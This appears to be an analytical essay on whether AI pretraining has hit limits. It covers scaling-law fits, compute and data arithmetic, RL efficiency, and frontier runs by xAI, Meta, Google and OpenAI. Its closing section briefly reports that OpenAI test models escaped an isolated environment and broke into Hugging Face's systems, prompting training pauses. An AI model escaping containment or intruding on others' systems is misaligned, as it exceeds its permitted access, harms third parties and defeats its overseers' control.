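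The original paper also gave one exponent a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which is so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the graph and found a range more than forty times as wide. The corrected fit implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the faulty fit implied about 70.

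### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about C = 6ND FLOP. With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger must train on 1% less text. This lowers the size term by α percent of its value and raises the data term by β percent of its value. The best split is where the two effects cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

The two terms therefore stay in the same proportion as C grows. Combining this with ND = C/6 gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), and putting that into A/N^α gives

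reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the 2022 exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.154. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154) = 0.70, a cut of about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. With the corrected exponents, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and halving it takes about 49 times as much compute.

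The corrected fit gives these values for runs far larger than any behind it:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.143 | 1.960 | |
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Each step takes ten times the compute of the last and brings about two-thirds of the gain, so the compute needed per unit of improvement rises roughly 15-fold each time. If the law is right, it was already rising this way when GPT-3 and GPT-4 impressed people. The law would therefore predict GPT-4.5's high cost and modest improvement, which aren't by themselves evidence of a new limit.

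### Has the curve bent?

The best public test of the law's predictions comes from Marin, an open research project. Its researchers published a forecast of the final loss of the largest model in their Delphi series before they trained it, using only runs with at most 1/300 of that model's compute. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss at 10²³ FLOP.

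An error of only 0.2% of the loss is impressive, but it corresponds to a much larger share of the compute because so little reducible loss remains. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, it is equivalent to about 11% of the compute at 10²³ FLOP and about 40% at 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 probably used about 2,000 times as much compute as Marin's largest run, so the test provides little evidence about the scale where people reported a performance ceiling.

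Some other results depart from the simple law, but not always toward a performance ceiling. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) reports that the largest models tested, which had about a billion parameters, reached a lower loss than a Chinchilla-style fit predicted. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the sum of two power laws instead of one, because the slope can change with scale.

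The loss curve can also bend before reaching a ceiling, because a model learns some kinds of text faster than others. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. The quickly learned kinds run out of reducible loss first, and the slowly learned kinds then determine how fast the total loss falls.

Suppose two kinds of text start with equal reducible loss, which falls as C^(−0.3) for one and C^(−0.1) for the other. The first tenfold increase in compute removes 35% of the combined reducible loss. After a millionfold increase, the next tenfold removes 22% of what remains. Someone who had fitted a single power law to the early runs would see a disappointing slowdown, even though the loss on each kind of text was still following its original power law.

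Poorly chosen settings can also look like a performance limit. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible scaling law in small models when they tried only four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256 combinations. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, but a company that can afford only one huge run still can't easily tell bad tuning from a fundamental problem.

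#### Nobody knows where the floor is

The irreducible loss E is the closest thing pretraining has to a performance ceiling, and its value depends heavily on which formula researchers choose. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla law makes errors of several percent when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. They replaced it with

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

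where k lets size and data interact. Setting k = 1 recovers the old law. The reducible loss now falls as C^(−kαβ/(α+β)), and their fitted values imply the following for two sets of training runs, their own and a public collection called Farseer:

| Runs and law | Floor E | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's runs, old law | 1.75 | 31% | × 70 |
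| Meta's runs, new law | 1.14 | 21% | × 740 |
| Farseer runs, old law | 0.45 | 25% | × 230 |
| Farseer runs, new law | 0.03 | 15% | × 15,000 |

The new law puts the floor lower, so more of the loss is reducible, and removing a smaller percentage of it can be the same improvement. The smaller percentage therefore doesn't make the new law more pessimistic. Both laws match the measured losses inside the tested range to within 1% on average. Videau and colleagues explain that none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't separate a fixed floor from a slowly falling term. The figure in "ten times the compute removes 30%" therefore depends partly on the assumed floor.

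Even with the formula settled, the data are consistent with very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for fits of the Chinchilla law that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. When extended to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. This is partly because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

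This makes it hard to detect a new limit from outside. A frontier run could need ten times the compute its developer had forecast and still be consistent with the earlier data. The public tests show no clear departure from the earlier trend, but they would probably have missed a moderate one at GPT-4.5's scale. OpenAI's own small runs would be a much more precise test if they used the same data and methods as the large one.

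### Why a small fall in loss can be worth a lot

Prediction error doesn't directly measure what customers pay for. It is an average over every token, so the predictable end of a common word counts as much as the digit that decides whether a calculation is right. A single average also hides differences in how prediction error falls for different kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) describes 255 models trained to measure those differences.

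Small errors also compound over long tasks. A model that has a 10% chance of failing each step of a 20-step task will complete it 12% of the time. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the failure rate per step by 34%, the same proportion by which it cuts the reducible loss, the success rate would rise to 25%, then 41%, then 55%. Each increase would improve the loss by less than the one before, but would raise the success rate by about the same amount. Real failure rates may not follow the loss this closely, but usefulness can grow steadily while the loss curve flattens.

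The evidence on the link between loss and capability is mixed. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. They also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on repeated or paraphrased text followed a single curve when their average accuracy on five reading and reasoning tests was plotted against loss.

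Marin's results may explain part of the disagreement. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, its models stayed close to chance on measures such as accuracy, which count only whether an answer is right, even when the probabilities behind their answers were improving smoothly. A researcher who looked only at those scores would have seen a plateau. All of these findings concern models before RL, which can raise scores a great deal without improving text prediction.

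### Running short of text

The law does imply a performance ceiling if the supply of text, D, is fixed, because the term B/D^β then stays constant however large the model becomes. With 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, the reducible loss on the corrected fit can't fall below 0.032. A developer with unlimited text would reach that level with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Text was not that scarce in 2024. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. The corrected fit calls for about 16 trillion tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP and 50 trillion at 10²⁷, and training would use the whole stock at about 4 × 10²⁸. But much of that text is low-quality, and developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the shortage would begin to matter sooner. Sutskever's remark that there is only one internet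 fits these numbers better as a forecast than as an explanation of what had already happened.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as new text, and that the value of further passes eventually fell to nothing. If four passes over 15 trillion tokens were as good as 60 trillion new ones, the 0.032 above would fall to 0.019.

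The more recent *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tries to go further, covering up to 64 passes over the data as well as paraphrases of the original text. Its formula, fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%. That is respectable for such small models, but a frontier developer would need far better precision, because going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP changes the total loss by less than 2%.

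*Pre-training under infinite compute* describes about 2,000 training runs, under the assumption that text is fixed and compute is unlimited. The best recipe strongly discourages each model from memorising its data, then averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Extrapolation suggests that it could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the text. The experiment used only 200 million tokens, 1/75,000 of the Llama 3 figure, so it is not safe to assume the same saving at the frontier. But it shows that developers can substitute compute for text, at least on a small scale, so part of the ceiling is an economic limit.

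### Reaching the same loss with less compute

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach every level of performance. If a new method needs a third of the compute for the same result, a developer who keeps using the same amount of compute gains as much as they would have from tripling it under the old method. Estimates of how quickly methods improve differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things.

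Epoch's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) looked at prediction error on standard texts between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind Epoch's capabilities index, used benchmark performance instead and estimated a reduction of about sixfold per year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how quickly later models match an earlier leading model's capabilities and estimated a 16- to 60-fold reduction per year, depending on the method.

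| Yearly fall in compute needed | For the same... | Time until a tenfold gain needs no extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | prediction error | 25 months |
| 6-fold | benchmark capability | 15 months |
| 16- to 60-fold | capability that a leading model has already reached | 7 to 10 months |

Only the threefold figure directly concerns the loss curve, and its data end in 2023. The sixfold figure includes gains from RL and other post-training. The highest estimates also include gains from imitation. A developer that is catching up can train on a leading model's answers and already knows which abilities are possible, so we can't infer from its savings how efficiently the leader could make further gains.

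OpenAI's compute per model grew about 3.2-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If the threefold estimate for yearly improvement in methods is right, effective compute grew close to tenfold a year, and about half of the expected progress in prediction came from better methods. Those improvements need researchers, whose salaries and experiments aren't included in the cost of the final training run.

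### Serving costs favour smaller models

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately go far beyond it to get small models that are cheap to run. A model takes about 2N FLOP to process or write one token, so if customers use T tokens over its lifetime,

total compute = 6ND + 2NT.

Suppose that a developer wants the loss that 10²⁴ FLOP would buy at the cheapest split, and expects customers to use 10 trillion tokens. The corrected fit gives these options, all with the same loss:

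| Parameters | Training tokens | Training (10²⁴ FLOP) | Serving (10²⁴ FLOP) | Total (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.00 | 1.92 | 2.92 |
| 48 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.26 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| 32 billion | 10.9 trillion | 2.09 | 0.64 | 2.73 |

Halving the model raises the training cost by 26% but cuts the total by 24%. At a third of the size, the extra training costs more than it saves. Below about 14 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough. These figures are rough, because the Chinchilla law is least accurate for small models trained on a lot of data.

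A developer that follows this logic will release smaller models as it gains customers, even if returns to size haven't changed. Reasoning models strengthen the incentive because they write long answers, which increases T. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to whether pretraining has reached a limit.

### How little a model learns from each RL attempt

Labs also have to weigh the cost of pretraining against the cost of RL, which Toby Ord thinks is extremely inefficient. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he argues this by comparing how much information each method gives a model to learn from.

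In pretraining, every token comes with the right answer. This supplies at most 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits once the model has become good at guessing. In RL on tasks that a computer can check, the model writes a long answer and then finds out only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. With answers of 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token it writes. With a million tokens, which Ord considers realistic for the hardest tasks, it gets at most 0.000001. He concludes that RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

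The arithmetic is sound, but bits are a poor measure of value, as Ord partly concedes. Many of the bits in pretraining describe details like the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas a bit from RL always concerns success at a task the developer chose. Developers can also give credit for partial success. Ord explains RL's evident achievements by saying that it teaches narrow skills deeply and does little for everything else. This is plausible, and it would explain why o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics but did badly on factual questions. However, o3-mini was also much smaller, which would hurt its factual knowledge with or without RL.

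### Was RL cheaper at the time, and is it still?

In late 2024 and early 2025, RL was almost certainly a cheaper way than further pretraining to raise scores on the benchmarks developers cared about. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 turning V3 into R1 and gained 6.6 points on Epoch's index, or about $45,000 a point. GPT-4.5's final training run cost a little under $400 million, and the model scored 8.8 points above GPT-4o, or about $45 million a point.

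The thousandfold difference greatly exaggerates the advantage. DeepSeek's figure excludes failed experiments, and OpenAI had already demonstrated that the approach worked. A point is also easier to gain from a lower starting level, and the index favours the kind of problem-solving that RL improves. R1 also writes longer answers, so its users pay part of the cost. Still, the combined effect of these factors would have to be very large to reverse the result.

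RL's hundredfold advantage for the next dollar shrinks as RL's share of compute grows. Under the simple formula used earlier, the advantage falls below tenfold once RL uses more than 10% as much compute as pretraining, a level DeepSeek reported for V3.2. It disappears when the two use equal compute, as xAI claimed for Grok 4. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected post-training to overtake pretraining in cost.

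RL's returns may also fall more abruptly than that formula allows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring them. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b).

R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the level at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and b sets the steepness. In an invented example with R₀ = 20%, R_max = 60% and b = 1, going from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid raises the score by 16 points, the next tenfold increase adds another 16, and the one after that adds only 3. Pretraining, by contrast, keeps removing about the same fraction of its remaining reducible loss with each tenfold increase. If developers were increasing RL compute tenfold every four months, in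 line with one estimate, a run in the middle of its curve could reach the flat part within eight months.

But R_max is specific to a training recipe, just as the 9.2 GHz record is specific to a chip design. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from about 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. A larger base model raised it to about 71%, and passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the RL compute. Any curve of this kind must also flatten eventually because a score can't exceed 100%, though harder problems can make room for new gains.

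Pretraining and RL are hard to treat as rivals because RL depends on the base model. RL can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, each with a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 6% chance of at least one success to learn from. If better pretraining raises the chance per attempt to 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to 47%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that pretraining compute can predict this kind of success over many attempts.

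The public figures on RL spending are too sparse to establish whether RL still bought more improvement per dollar than pretraining in 2026. The answer would also vary by task, since RL does much less to broaden factual knowledge than to improve coding. But once a developer's gains from RL begin to level off, a better base model can raise the level at which they plateau. This gives the developer a reason to spend more on pretraining even if the cost of lowering the loss hasn't changed.

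## AI pretraining: who kept scaling and who returned to it

The SR-71 showed what engineers could build for a customer who hardly cared about the price, but as far as outsiders know, no government or company has trained the largest model it could without worrying about who would pay to use it. The closest cases are a few developers that had more money than OpenAI or less need to charge for their models. There is better evidence about developers that returned to pretraining, because Google and OpenAI both reported new gains from it after late 2025.

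Developers of the leading closed models have almost stopped publishing their training compute. The next best evidence is outside estimates based on chip counts and electricity use, followed by developers' own general claims, and then guesses from a model's price or speed. However, some outside estimates are inferred from performance. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimated the compute behind Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. Researchers can't use such an estimate to study how compute affects performance, because it already depends on an assumed relationship between the two.

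### xAI and Grok 4

Elon Musk's xAI probably came closest to lifting the usual limits. Investors gave it billions of dollars before it had much revenue, and it spent heavily on Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, it was still the largest known training run in mid-2026. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million hours on H100 chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost an estimated $490 million. Epoch AI warns that these figures rely on vague statements from xAI.

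xAI still needed customers. It charged developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a twenty-fifth and a tenth of what OpenAI asked for GPT-4.5. A company that sells at those prices has a strong reason not to build an enormous model.

TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 44.4% at launch on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against 26.9% for the next best model. But that score is for a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel, so some of the lead came from extra compute per answer. Transformer reports that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better overall than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Sceptics took this as a sign of weak returns to scale, since most leading models after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, giving Grok 4 an advantage over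 them of roughly seven times or more.

Much of the extra compute did not go into pretraining, which weakens this argument. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said that it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, and that it used equal amounts on RL and pretraining. An equal split of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would put pretraining at 2.5 × 10²⁶, about the same as the 2.3 × 10²⁶ estimated for GPT-4.5.

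Even that may be too high. Epoch AI's two estimates imply that xAI's chips ran at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. At 35%, the rate used for the GPT-4.5 figure, 246 million chip-hours yield about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole run. RL also tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. In its study of Chinese developers' spending, Epoch assumed 15% to 35% of peak speed for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. xAI may have used faster, lower-precision arithmetic, which would narrow the gap. In any case, Grok 4 looks like a second pretraining run of about GPT-4.5's size, so we can't infer from it what a much larger run would bring.

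#### Did xAI's methods lag?

Defenders of scaling reply that xAI had worse methods than its rivals. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that the company had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

xAI's methods would have had to lag by more than a year to cancel its sevenfold advantage in compute. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given prediction error threefold a year, that advantage equals 21 months of progress. At sixfold a year, the higher estimate from benchmark scores, it equals 13 months. A six-month lag would have left xAI with an advantage of about three or four times, so inferior methods are a good partial explanation, but probably not the whole one.

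The reply also deserves suspicion because a developer could use it to excuse any disappointing large run. Someone could test it by training small models with each developer's methods and comparing their losses, but outsiders don't have access to those methods.

xAI has continued since then. Backlist, a website that copies Musk's posts, has one saying that a model called V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training and that RL would begin within days. Musk gave no number of training tokens, so we can't work out the compute. He also mentioned a large amount of added data from the coding tool Cursor, which could improve the model at any scale.

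In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's second site, Colossus 2, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Each H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts with the overheads Epoch assumed for Grok 4, so the site could power about 550,000 of them. The largest training systems of 2024 had about 100,000. xAI therefore had enough hardware for a far larger training run, though it could also use the same chips for serving customers or reinforcement learning.

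### Meta's Behemoth and Aramco's Metabrain

Meta made its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away, so it didn't need to recover their cost from users. In April 2025 it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training and was already using to teach the smaller Llama 4 models. It never released Behemoth.

In its launch post for Llama 4, Meta described Behemoth, a model that used 288 billion parameters per token and had a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND (six times parameters times tokens) gives at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI puts Behemoth's compute at more than three times GPT-4's and adds that the model did not clearly beat the best models from rival companies.

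Meta's decision to hold back Behemoth is weak evidence against returns to scale, because Meta had already paid for most of the training. But the smaller Llama 4 models also disappointed developers, which suggests a problem with Meta's data or methods that had little to do with size. Behemoth was also probably smaller than GPT-4.5.

State-funded training runs provide even less evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its Metabrain model, though it labels the estimate low-precision. That is about half of GPT-4's compute and about 2% of Grok 4's. Aramco could have afforded a much bigger run, but it had little reason to lead the field, and American export controls limited the chips it could buy.

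| Developer | Limits mostly lifted | Limits that remained |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Money, size of a single site | Chip deliveries, methods, the need to sell at ordinary prices |
| Meta | Money, the price of the model | Methods, data, the need for a model that outsiders would choose |
| Aramco | Money | Chips, experience, any strong reason to lead |

A government could in principle have trained a larger model in secret, as the United States flew Mach 3 aircraft before announcing them, but the training run would be harder to hide than the aircraft were. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 170 megawatts, and Epoch found evidence of GPT-4.5's cluster partly in satellite images. Overclockers are limited to chips designed for ordinary buyers. The richest AI developers faced a similar but milder limit because they all waited for the same few suppliers.

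### What Google said about Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces, Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed the model's gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the pretraining team had "delivered a drastic jump", that the difference between versions 2.5 and 3 was as big as any Google had seen, and that there were "No walls in sight!"

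Vinyals was in a position to know, but he was also promoting a product and gave no numbers. Outsiders couldn't tell whether "improving pre-training" meant a larger run or a better way of doing one of the same size. Kellogg inferred that Gemini 3 was very large because it did well on factual questions, and accuracy on those rises with size among models whose sizes are public. That inference fails if Google used better data instead. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, stated without citing a source that Gemini 3 had a trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5.

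If Tunguz is right, Gemini 3 is still evidence that work on pretraining paid off. It just isn't evidence about scale.

Anthropic disclosed less about its Mythos models of 2026. As of late November it had published no figures for their prediction error, and no public estimate of their training compute seems to exist. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy worker quoted by thezvi, suspected without inside information that such figures appear in the unredacted version of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December, which may explain its silence. Without these figures, the Mythos models can't yet count as evidence for or against pretraining, however capable they are.

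### OpenAI's new base models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, on 23 April 2026. A few weeks earlier, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model to Kantrowitz as "a new base, as a new pretrain". He said it was the result of about two years of research, and that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the infrastructure for large runs.

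If those dates are right, the work began in 2024 and continued through 2025, while GPT-5 made it look as if OpenAI had moved on from pretraining. Some of what looks from outside like a return to pretraining was work that had never stopped and took two years to produce a model.

OpenAI also said that GPT-5.5 matched the response speed of GPT-5.4, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). I would put almost no weight on this as evidence that the two models are similar in size, because OpenAI was moving to newer machines that can run a bigger model just as fast.

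GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI said the run behind it was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretrain, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals. He said much of the compute had gone into safety and alignment, which makes pretraining's share even harder to guess.

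Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed the figure of roughly 100,000 chips and said they were Grace Blackwell models. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* at one point gives the figure as 100,000 server racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, that would be over seven million GPUs, so Huang surely meant chips. He also said that 400,000 GPUs would come online for what came next.

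#### Did GPT-6 use more compute than GPT-4.5?

In September 2025 Epoch AI had forecast that it probably would. Epoch expected RL to grow until it was no longer a low-compute alternative, and it knew that OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. It also listed reasons for doubt, including shortages of good text and suitable tasks for RL.

A rough check is possible from the chip count. The newer chips have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them at 40% of peak perform

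100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

At that rate, OpenAI would have matched GPT-4.5's estimated compute in 27 days. Even if the entire run had been RL at 12.5% of peak, matching it would have taken 85 days. Developers usually train flagship models for around three months or longer, so Epoch's forecast was very likely right about total compute. OpenAI's description of the run as its largest also supports the forecast.

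We know less about pretraining alone. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take 116 days of pretraining at 40% of peak, so we can't tell from the chip count whether Josh You was right to expect no pretraining run of that size before 2027. Nobody seems to have published a compute estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026 that is much better than this sort of arithmetic.

### Why a better model doesn't reveal what pretraining added

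Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's capabilities index, one point below the figure in another Epoch table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162. OpenAI changed both the pretraining and the RL between its two models, and the effects of the two changes don't simply add up, so these scores don't show how much of Astra's lead came from its huge training run.

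Suppose a developer could test every combination of an old and a new base model with old and new RL. These scores are invented:

| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40 | 55 |
| New base model | 50 | 75 |

The old model scores 40 and the new one scores 75, an improvement of 35 points. Better pretraining adds 10 of those points if the developer upgrades the base model before the RL, and 20 if it does so afterward, because a better base also makes the new RL more effective. Outsiders normally see only the two scores, so they can't calculate how much pretraining added in either order.

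Even people at OpenAI emphasise different causes. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview by thetranscriptdesk, the researcher Yann Dubois attributed the sudden progress of 2026 partly to RL, which had expanded beyond problems with easily checked answers. He also said that OpenAI's models were helping to write the tools used to train later models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, puts more weight on prediction error. Both could be right, since each may be describing the part of the work he knows best.

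It would help if leading companies published benchmark scores for base models before any RL, but they mostly publish scores for finished products. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law could relate a base model's accuracy on several popular tests to its training budget, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Predicting accuracy directly from the budget also worked better than predicting the loss first and then using it to predict accuracy. A developer could fit such a law to its small models and publish how far its largest model scored above or below the prediction.

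### The loss began to fall again

Prediction error on unseen text is the other useful comparison. A developer can measure it on the base model, before RL begins, so any improvement has to come from pretraining. OpenAI published this measurement in November 2026.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen the measure to flatter its latest models. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI's researchers were already using error on internal code, which they had deliberately kept out of the training data, as their core metric for GPT-4.5.

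Microsoft soon added a figure for its own MAI-2, measured on the same text with the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). It described the result as roughly comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2, close to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.819 | 44% |
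| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

The error fell by about 0.09 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly more than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Among OpenAI's regular releases, nearly all of this drop came in 2026, after the flat stretch that ended with GPT-5.2. thezvi describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap to the next internal model.

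Toby Ord's worry about the change of tokenizer matters less for the fall that began with GPT-5.3 than for the flat stretch, because the tokenizer changed earlier, with GPT-4o. If OpenAI failed to correct GPT-4's score, the proper figure would be higher, perhaps 0.96. The total improvement since GPT-4 would then be larger, and some of it would have happened earlier than the graph suggests. OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out text, all of it code, which is a more serious weakness. The models might have improved less on other kinds of writing.

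This is good evidence that GPT-4's error was not a performance ceiling. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have reached 0.82 in 2024 just by trying harder, because by 2026 the company had better chips and two more years of research. The later coal plants had a similar advantage over Eddystone. GPT-4.5 is better evidence about 2024, since it predicted text better than GPT-4 with the chips and methods of the time.

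#### How much of the fall came from compute?

We can't tell from the loss figures how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. We also can't tell how much effective compute the improvement represents, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. If we use the exponents from the corrected Chinchilla fit and assume that all of GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was reducible, a fall to 0.819 would take about 1.8 times the effective compute. If only 0.2 of it was reducible, the same fall would take about 30 times. Pachocki attributes the gains to both research and compute, which is compatible with either figure.

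It's also unclear how much the lower loss improved capability. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that it began getting groundbreaking results once it upgraded to the model at about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but points out that many other things were improving at the same time.

Epoch's index gives little support for a sudden jump. It rose about 13 points from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to Astra in September 2026, or 17 a year, up from an average of 14 a year since September 2024. So the loss went from nearly flat to falling steeply, while measured capability grew only a little faster than before. The tests in the index may miss what better pretraining provides, RL may have been contributing less than it had in 2025, or prediction error may matter less than Pachocki thinks. I don't see how anyone could choose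 between these explanations with the public data.

Pachocki seems to regard 2023 to 2025 as a lull. Around the release of GPT-5.5, he told reporters that the last few years had been "surprisingly slow", according to taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. By then he had seen the error figures, which the public had not.

### Can clusters keep growing fast enough?

More money doesn't immediately produce more training compute. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* collects growth rates from Epoch AI and other researchers. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the performance of the largest AI supercomputers has grown only about 2.5-fold a year. Developers made up some of the difference by lengthening training runs about 1.5-fold a year.

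Those two factors multiply to 3.75, which is short of five, and the second can't continue for long. If training runs started at 100 days and got 1.5 times longer every year, they would take about 11 months after three years, and their methods would be out of date by the time they finished. Developers can also combine several sites or devote a larger share of their chips to one run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, but both options have limits too.

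The total supply of chips also limits scaling. Epoch AI argues that for scaling to continue, the world would have to build AI computing capacity faster than it already does, when capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If training compute grows more slowly in the late 2020s, limited chip supply would be an obvious explanation that doesn't depend on what a larger model could learn.

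### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused RL training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks after its own incidents.

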